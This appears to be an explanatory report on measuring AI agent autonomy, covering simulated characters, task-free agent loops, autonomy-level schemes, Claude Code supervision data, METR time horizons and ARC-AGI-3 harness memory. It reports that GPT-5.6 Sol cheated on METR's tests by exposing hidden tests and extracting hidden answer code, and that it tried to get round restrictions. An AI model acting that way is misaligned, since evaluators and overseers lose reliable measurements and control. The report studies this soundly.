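The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters passed on the invitation, and five of the twelve who were invited turned up at the right time. As with *isnād*, people supplied the aim and the system carried it out.

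The team then interviewed the characters with some of these parts switched off. A hundred people watched replays of a character's life and ranked different versions of its answers by how believable they were. TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed to rank players of online games, turned the rankings into scores.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Memory, reflection and planning | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
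| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Answers written by human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Only the differences between scores matter. Removing reflection lowered the score by 3.01 points, then removing planning lowered it by another 1.24, and then removing memory lowered it by another 4.43. The team removed the parts in a fixed order, so the individual losses might have been different in another order. The crowdworkers were ordinary online workers playing a role, and their score isn't the highest that people could achieve.

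Every version except the crowdworkers' used the same model, so the differences in how convincing the characters were among these versions came from the software around it. The comparison directly measures apparent agency, and it helps explain why Moltbook's agents, which had saved personalities and memories, seemed to many observers to have lives of their own. But the raters judged only whether the answers were believable, and a character can be believable while pursuing an aim that somebody else gave it.

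### Szeider's study: a loop with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents without giving them a task. A harness called the model repeatedly, fed its earlier output back to it, and let it save notes in persistent memory. Szeider ran this setup 18 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The agents kept running and their output stayed coherent. Szeider sorted their behaviour into three patterns: some agents started projects and continued them over many cycles, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and some developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

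Talk about consciousness can therefore arise without anyone asking for it. This weakens the argument that a thoughtful post on the subject probably had a human author, but it doesn't show that the Moltbook posts arose this way, because the agents had owners, personality files and one another's posts to respond to.

Even without a task, the models received a prompt describing their situation. Reading that it runs in a continuous loop with its own memory may well lead a model to write about itself. OpenClaw's personality template, which describes the model as "becoming someone", could have a similar effect. Lewis thinks the reflective tone on Moltbook comes more from such files than from the models' training. Szeider's results suggest that the model matters too, since different models in the same loop behaved differently.

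The laboratory agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had a timer, memory and wide permissions, but they almost never started projects unasked. Szeider's agents did so regularly. The two studies used different models, which may be part of the reason. The harnesses also differed. In Szeider's loop, the model had to take another step each time, while OpenClaw's heartbeat message included an instruction to report that all was well if nothing needed attention. Running the same models in both harnesses would show how much of the difference comes from that message.

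## Coding agents: running time, freedom and difficulty of the task

Saying that a coding agent can "work for five hours" may mean that a person would need five hours for the same task, that the model runs for five hours, or that its user can leave it alone for that long. These durations can be very different for the same task. They are easier to compare in coding agents than on Moltbook because the software records when a user approves a step or interrupts.

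### One agent at five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level can change while ability stays the same, they place one agent with a fixed model and tools at each level in turn.

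Their example is an agent that researches an economics report, but a coding agent is just as good an example. Suppose the shop owner whose agent changed the closing time now wants a page where customers can reserve goods.

| Level | Owner's role | How the reservation page gets built |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the work and writes the page. The agent suggests code, and nothing happens until the owner accepts it. |
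| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent divide the work. The owner can edit the agent's code or take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes everything, but asks about the owner's preferences, such as how long to hold an item. The owner can request changes but can't take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles such questions itself. It contacts the owner only if it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval, such as putting the page online. |
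| 5 | Observer | The agent builds the page and puts it online. The owner can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene. |

Feng and colleagues reserve level 4, where the user is an "approver", for agents that need approval only occasionally. They worry that an approver with so little to do will stop reading the requests and agree to everything. Claude Code's manual mode requires constant approvals, so it gives the agent much less freedom than level 4, even though the name "approver" also seems to fit its user.

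An agent can have a high level of autonomy with few abilities. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

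Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy also allows the user to be another AI agent. In the Bun port, for example, other Claude sessions checked each translation and rejected faulty work. A session supervised this closely has limited autonomy under that definition, even when no person is watching. It has much more if only human involvement counts.

### Rating capability and permission separately

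Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all from the oil company ExxonMobil, think the five user roles leave out what the agent can do and what could happen if it makes a mistake, both of which an organization needs to know. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, they give each system two ratings.

The capability rating runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognizes patterns when someone calls it, a C3 system completes tasks people define, and a C5 system can run a whole operation. The permission rating runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other protection against harm. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only the policies.

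An organization rates capability first, which gives the highest permission it should consider. It then chooses a permission level according to the risk. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at their company, both one level below that ceiling:

- One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, because a repair job that nobody checks could corrupt other data.
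- The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. They rate it C3 but allow it only to advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of general intelligence, likewise treat autonomy as a separate choice about deployment.

#### Does ability limit how much freedom is sensible?

The two ratings aren't really independent. If an agent breaks the website every third time it edits it, the owner shouldn't let it put pages online alone. Zheng and colleagues accept this, so capability limits autonomy in their scheme. Mirsky's scale goes further by including an agent's judgement about when to hand over control in its level of autonomy.

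Ability also affects the result of the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a helper gets more involved each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. By this test, the shop's agent might be at level 5 for changing opening hours and level 2 for building a reservation page, even though its settings are the same for both. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which isn't the same as how much freedom its developer gives it.

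A single ceiling for each system is too simple, though. A better rule is to ask whether the system is good enough for the particular job and how much harm a mistake would do. A thermostat would rate C1 at best, which in Zheng and colleagues' scheme limits it to A1, where it would act only when a person called on it, yet thermostats have acted alone for decades without trouble. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of ceilings doesn't include this exception.

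More freedom doesn't always mean more risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval first. If the user routinely gives that approval, the two agents are about equally risky.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much freedom people give a coding agent in everyday use. The team timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By this definition, the shop owner's four calls would count as one turn if the edit needed no approval.

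The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

Users' habits also differed with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
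| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. Users who check every action in advance have little reason to interrupt. Anthropic sees the pattern as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong, and the figures fit that reading. Experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

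The comparison doesn't prove that experience changes users' behavior. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automation from the start.

Claude also ends many turns itself, so the length of a turn evidently depends on the model's behaviour as well as on how long users let it run. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

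#### Why the longest turns grew

Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the growth stayed smooth when new models came out. It suggests that regular users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work, while the product improved. This is plausible, although a new model could also produce smooth growth if people switched to it gradually.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither change would mean that Claude had become less able to work alone.

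Running time also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast. If generating text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the fast mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes without changing how much freedom the user had given Claude.

Data from Anthropic's staff are somewhat better evidence that people were giving Claude more freedom. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But these employees know the product unusually well, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

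### A high autonomy score for a routine check

For the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its developer service. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. The team then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

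| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health during a heartbeat | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Routine heartbeat checks received one of the highest autonomy scores that Anthropic lists, and almost the lowest possible risk score. Such a check may only involve reading a status page and reporting that all is well. The checks probably scored high on autonomy because a timer started them and nobody was giving instructions at the time. Repairing a live website is harder and riskier, but it scored lower on autonomy, presumably because a person was more involved. A high autonomy score therefore isn't evidence that an agent is doing difficult work or has ideas of its own.

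The scores are rough because Claude produced them without fixed criteria for each number, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. The researchers consider the scores useful for comparing actions, but not exact. They also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer reviewed the result later. The data don't show how long any customer's agent ran, because the researchers sampled individual calls and couldn't join them into sessions.

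The Claude Code figures come from whole sessions, but they cover one product, used mostly for programming, over a few months. They also include only interactive use, so they probably leave out jobs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, some of which may run the longest. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, which ran to April 2026, also covered only interactive sessions.

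### METR's time horizon

The best-known figures for how long AI systems can work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, but these figures measure task difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR says explicitly that the time horizon does not show how long an agent can act autonomously.

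METR measures a model's horizon as follows:

1. It assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
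3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half.

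#### A worked example

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to work out the slope. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

*b* · log₂(289/27) = ln 4

The logarithm on the left is about 3.42 and ln 4 is about 1.386, so *b* is about 0.41 per doubling. This means the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

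For a one-hour task, log₂(289/60) is about 2.27, and

*P*(60) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405 × 2.27)) ≈ 0.71

The curve therefore predicts about 71% success on one-hour tasks. The length of task an agent can usefully take on depends heavily on the success rate the user needs. A user who can check the result and try again may accept 50%, which allows tasks of up to 289 minutes, but one who needs 80% would have to keep to tasks of up to 27 minutes, about a tenth as long.

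The 71% is an average, and the chance of success varies between one-hour tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Success doesn't always fall smoothly as tasks get longer, so a smooth falling curve describes some models badly. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a discussion of the Opus 4.5 result, one participant noted that some models do better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

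#### What counts as one long task

METR counts only work that people can't easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, even if one person would need a thousand hours to solve them all. A typical long task would be fixing faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

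By this rule, much of the Bun port consisted of many short tasks, because dozens of sessions could share the work of translation. Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years therefore doesn't mean the model had a time horizon anywhere near that long.

### Recent values

METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. A few tasks or a small change in the analysis can then change the estimate greatly. In March, for example, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

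The newest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gave the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

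At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) calculated a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which implies growth of about 3.6 times a year. *How to game the METR plot* casts doubt on such trends because there are few long tasks, and one extra success can be enough to keep a new model on the trend line. The longer tasks in the November update should reduce this problem.

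The models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore refers to a week of work with an answer that a program can check, which many week-long jobs don't have.

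#### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

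METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

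METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models.

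The wording of the prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the result reflects the test set-up as well as the model.

#### Horizons in everyday work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google released on real tasks inside the companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

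Part of this gap arises because METR bases a task's length on the time taken by skilled testers who are new to it. An OpenAI researcher who already knows the project might finish the same work much faster. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long.

Much of the rest probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The companies and METR also used different tasks and definitions of success, so we can't tell from Naam's ratios how much each difference contributes. But the ratios are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably do in an office.

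### Task length, running time and time left alone

Suppose a freelance programmer would need four hours to build the reservation page, and the agent needs 40 minutes. The owner could supervise the agent closely or hardly at all. The figures below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| | Owner approves each step | Agent runs in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time a programmer would need | 4 hours | 4 hours |
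| Time the agent spends working | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Longest stretch without the owner | 1 minute | 40 minutes |

The first row describes the task's difficulty, the second depends mainly on the speed of the model and its tools, and the third depends heavily on permissions. All three differ from elapsed time. If the agent asks for a password at six in the evening and the owner replies at nine the next morning, the job takes more than 15 hours, but the agent spends nearly all of that time waiting.

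Anthropic compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. It warned that the two weren't directly comparable, but still concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and called the difference a "deployment overhang".

The comparison offers little support for that conclusion. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same job. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so a user has good reason to check on it before it finishes.

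Anthropic's other evidence is stronger, particularly that its staff intervened less often while results improved. But if agents reach 80% success only on short tasks in real work, as Naam's figures suggest, the short turns in Claude Code may reflect sensible supervision more than unnecessary caution. Researchers could test this by giving similar users the same tasks and randomly varying how often the agent has to ask. If the results were equally good with fewer questions, the users could safely have granted more freedom.

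Agents can also take freedom that nobody granted, as in incidents OpenAI reported to METR, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round restrictions.

### Does the agent start anything itself?

An agent with a horizon of a week and permission to do anything might still do nothing until someone gives it a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) tries to measure how much systems act on their own initiative. It scores them from 0 to 5 on seven aspects of self-directed behaviour, once while they are working for a user and once while they are idle. Claude Code averaged 2.29 at work and 0.57 when idle, and its idle score came entirely from runs that users had scheduled.

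Presgraves's main test is to remove every trigger, including user messages, timers and outside events, and see whether the system still does anything. Activity that follows a schedule counts as level 2, however clever the work is. A routine heartbeat check would probably be rated level 2, although Anthropic's study gave such checks 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy. The ratings differ because Anthropic's score depends on whether a person is directing the action at that moment, while Presgraves's level depends on where the action came from.

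Only one system, a companion program called Airi, passed Presgraves's test. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only person who scored the systems, a conflict of interest he discloses. He had used Airi for about eleven months, but he scored the other five systems mainly from documentation.

The result also depends on how Presgraves treats timers. If a clock wakes the system to do something predictable, he counts the clock as a trigger. If the clock only gives the system a chance to run, and the system's internal state determines what happens next, he counts the clock as part of the machinery. This distinction helps describe what a model contributes after it wakes, but it can't show that the system would have started without the clock. A heartbeat with no checklist, which leaves the model to choose what to do, might pass his test, but it would still stop if someone switched off the timer.

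## ARC-AGI-3: one model scored with two kinds of memory

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, so either can cause a low score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, had GPT-6 Astra play the same games with two harnesses that differ mainly in what they keep from one call to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same both times.

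### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes how the games work. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses from a few actions, which can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that general knowledge would be of little use.

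Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player who forgets those rules has to work them out again.

The foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

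### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Only actions count, so a model can generate as much text as it likes before each one. For a completed level, the score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline is the upper-median player among those who completed the level, which means third place out of four or five. The foundation had first used the second-best player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave a single lucky run too much influence. The cap of 1.15 limits the credit for an unexpected shortcut. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and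 the later documentation both put the maximum at 1.15.)

Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a five-level game is 30 actions, and a model needs 40. Its level score is (30/40)² = 56.25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fourth has a weight of 4/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 4/15. The level therefore adds 56.25 × 4/15 = 15 points to a game score out of 100. A model that matched the baseline would get 26.7 points for the level.

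If the same model had forgotten a rule and taken another 20 actions to rediscover it, it would have used 60 actions in total, 50% more. Its level score would have fallen to 25%, and the level would have added only 6.7 points, less than half as many as before.

A model that completes only the first four levels can't score above 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games. To limit costs, the foundation ends an attempt when the model has used five times the human median on a level.

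### OpenAI's explanation of a low score

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's difficulty to the harness.

Models such as Sol produce hidden reasoning before each visible reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and conclusions that led to them. The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

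Suppose Sol presses a key, sees a block turn, and reasons that blocks turn only when they touch a wall. If its visible reply contains only the next key, the next call will include the move and the picture but not the rule, so Sol will have to infer it again. If it also writes the rule in its reply, the rule remains available until truncation removes that message.

OpenAI ran the games with a harness that returned Sol's earlier reasoning on each call and used compaction instead of truncation. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI says that Sol thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

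OpenAI ran the test itself and had an interest in a higher score. It also changed both settings at once, so its figures can't show how much each one contributed. But the model and the games stayed the same, so the harness is the most likely cause of such a large rise. Even with good memory, Sol was not an expert player. OpenAI estimated from the logs of human games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

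According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. When Astra came out in September, the foundation published both kinds of score.

### What each harness keeps

The foundation calls its own minimal version the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the features each company designed for managing its models' context. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes both in detail.

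| Material from earlier calls | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Game screens and the model's visible replies | Keeps them until the history is too long, then drops the oldest | Keeps them until the history is too long, then replaces them with a summary |
| Hidden reasoning | Drops it after every action | Returns it on later calls and uses it when writing the summary |
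| Invitation to write notes for later | Yes | No |

The Standard harness gives the model some memory, since Astra could see its recent moves and carry forward anything it chose to write in its replies. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models. For one game, it invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded three changes to two mechanisms, in order. A line like that can preserve a plan in little space, but only if the model recognizes that the plan is worth writing down.

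### Astra's scores

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The scores are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
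| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two well-known figures are the highest scores in their columns, and they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the columns differ by 36 to 80 points. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to score a single run rather than an average. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly measure any further improvement.

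In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so Astra should have produced little or no hidden reasoning for the Provider Adapter to preserve, yet it scored 96.7%. Retained reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 61.5-point difference in that row. Compaction is a more likely cause, although the two harnesses also format the history differently.

With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the hidden reasoning and be lost after the next action.

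Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for a level includes only people who completed it, so Astra was more efficient than typical successful players. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. It now finds that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

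### When a lost fact can't be found again

Lencevicius, a Microsoft researcher, wanted to know when a harness's memory determines whether an agent succeeds and when it affects only the cost. For the main experiment, he built short artificial tasks in which an agent learns a fact early, does routine work, and then needs the fact to choose one of ten answers. The agent could look the fact up again in only half of the tasks. He ran each of 200 tasks both with the full history and with only the most recent 24,000 tokens.

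The table shows how often OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, a low-cost reasoning model, chose correctly when it had seen the fact too long ago for the truncated history to include it.

| | Full history | Truncated history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can look the fact up again | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Agent can't look it up again | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

Fifteen out of 200 is 7.5%, about what guessing among ten answers would produce. Truncation cost 92.5 points when the fact was gone for good and nothing when it wasn't, so the difference between the two penalties is

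(100 − 7.5) − (100 − 100) = 92.5 points

As Lencevicius acknowledges, an agent is bound to fail if it needs a fact that the harness has deleted. The result is useful because of the contrast with the other row, where the model detected that the fact was missing and looked it up, which took some extra work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed the same contrast. It succeeded 0 times out of 200 when the fact was gone and 200 times when it could look the fact up. Without the fact, it declined to choose an answer, while gpt-6-luna nearly always guessed.

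When the harness prompted gpt-6-luna to carry forward notes of its own choosing, success on the lost facts rose from 7.5% to only 28.5%. The notes contained the right fact in 21.5% of the tasks, and the model used it every time. In the rest, the model hadn't written the fact down, presumably because nothing had yet shown that it would matter.

Summaries combined with notes did better, but mainly on tasks that depended on conclusions the model had worked out from clues. The model succeeded on 92% of those tasks and on 43% of the tasks that depended on a fact it had seen. Lencevicius hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

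ARC-AGI-3 lies between his two conditions. A model that forgets a rule can usually rediscover it by trying things out, but every trial is an action, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for extra actions. Forgetting can therefore lower the score even when the model completes the level. It can also use up the permitted actions before the model finishes.

#### Splitting the difference into parts

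The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in several ways, so Lencevicius changed one feature at a time. He used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and began with the Standard harness.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 9.2 |
| Summaries in place of dropping old messages | 63.1 |
| The same, without the invitation to write notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter (summaries and retained reasoning, no invitation) | 71.8 |

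With summaries alone, the model recovered 86% of the 62.6-point gap, even though it still lost its hidden reasoning after every action. This is consistent with Astra's high score at the setting without reasoning. Retained reasoning mattered more when the model wasn't prompted to take notes, which makes sense if notes and retained reasoning partly serve the same purpose.

The exact shares are unreliable because each score comes from one run per game. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. In another case, a run that had scored 71 was replaced because of a technical failure, and Lencevicius's new run scored 18. If the earlier run counts, retained reasoning accounts for 35% of the gap instead of 57%. He had also picked games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help a great deal. Two of the Standard runs reached a 12-hour time limit, but the limit wasn't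 the main cause of the gap, which was still 54 points over the first 150 actions of each run.

The results also varied widely between games. Summaries raised the score from 5 to 100 in one game, but in another even the full Provider Adapter raised it only from 6 to 14.

ARC Prize's published runs of the same Gemini model on all 25 public games suggest that memory matters more as a game goes on. On the first two levels, the model completed 83% of those it reached with the Standard harness and 94% with the Provider Adapter. From the fourth level on, it completed 58% and 84%, respectively. Lencevicius cautions that these rates largely reflect where each run stopped, so they don't establish that the benefit grows.

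### What stayed the same and what didn't

Astra's weights didn't change, so the harness can account for 36 points or more on this test. Anyone who saw only the 62.7% score would have underestimated what the model could do. Retained reasoning, compaction, the invitation to write notes and the format of the history all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show whether any one of them was responsible.

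It also doesn't show that the same memory would help another model as much. Sol reached 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra reached 62.7% on the semi-private games without either. The two sets differ in difficulty, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the private games are harder, while its testing policy says the public ones are. Even so, the gap is large enough that Astra was very likely the better player. Testing Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter would settle the matter.

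A weaker model may have fewer conclusions worth keeping. With Google's version of the Provider Adapter, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 9 of the 25 public games, compared with none in the Standard harness, a clear gain but still far from Astra's near-perfect result. Lencevicius also had to abandon a test of retained reasoning because his chosen model reasoned so little when it saw the clues that there was almost nothing to retain. Memory can also preserve errors, as in the *Pokémon* trapdoor example.

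Other changes to a harness also affect models differently. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that repeatedly revises a harness based on earlier attempts. Without access to the answer checks, the procedure raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 71.4% and lowered GPT-5.4's from 75.3% to 69.7%.

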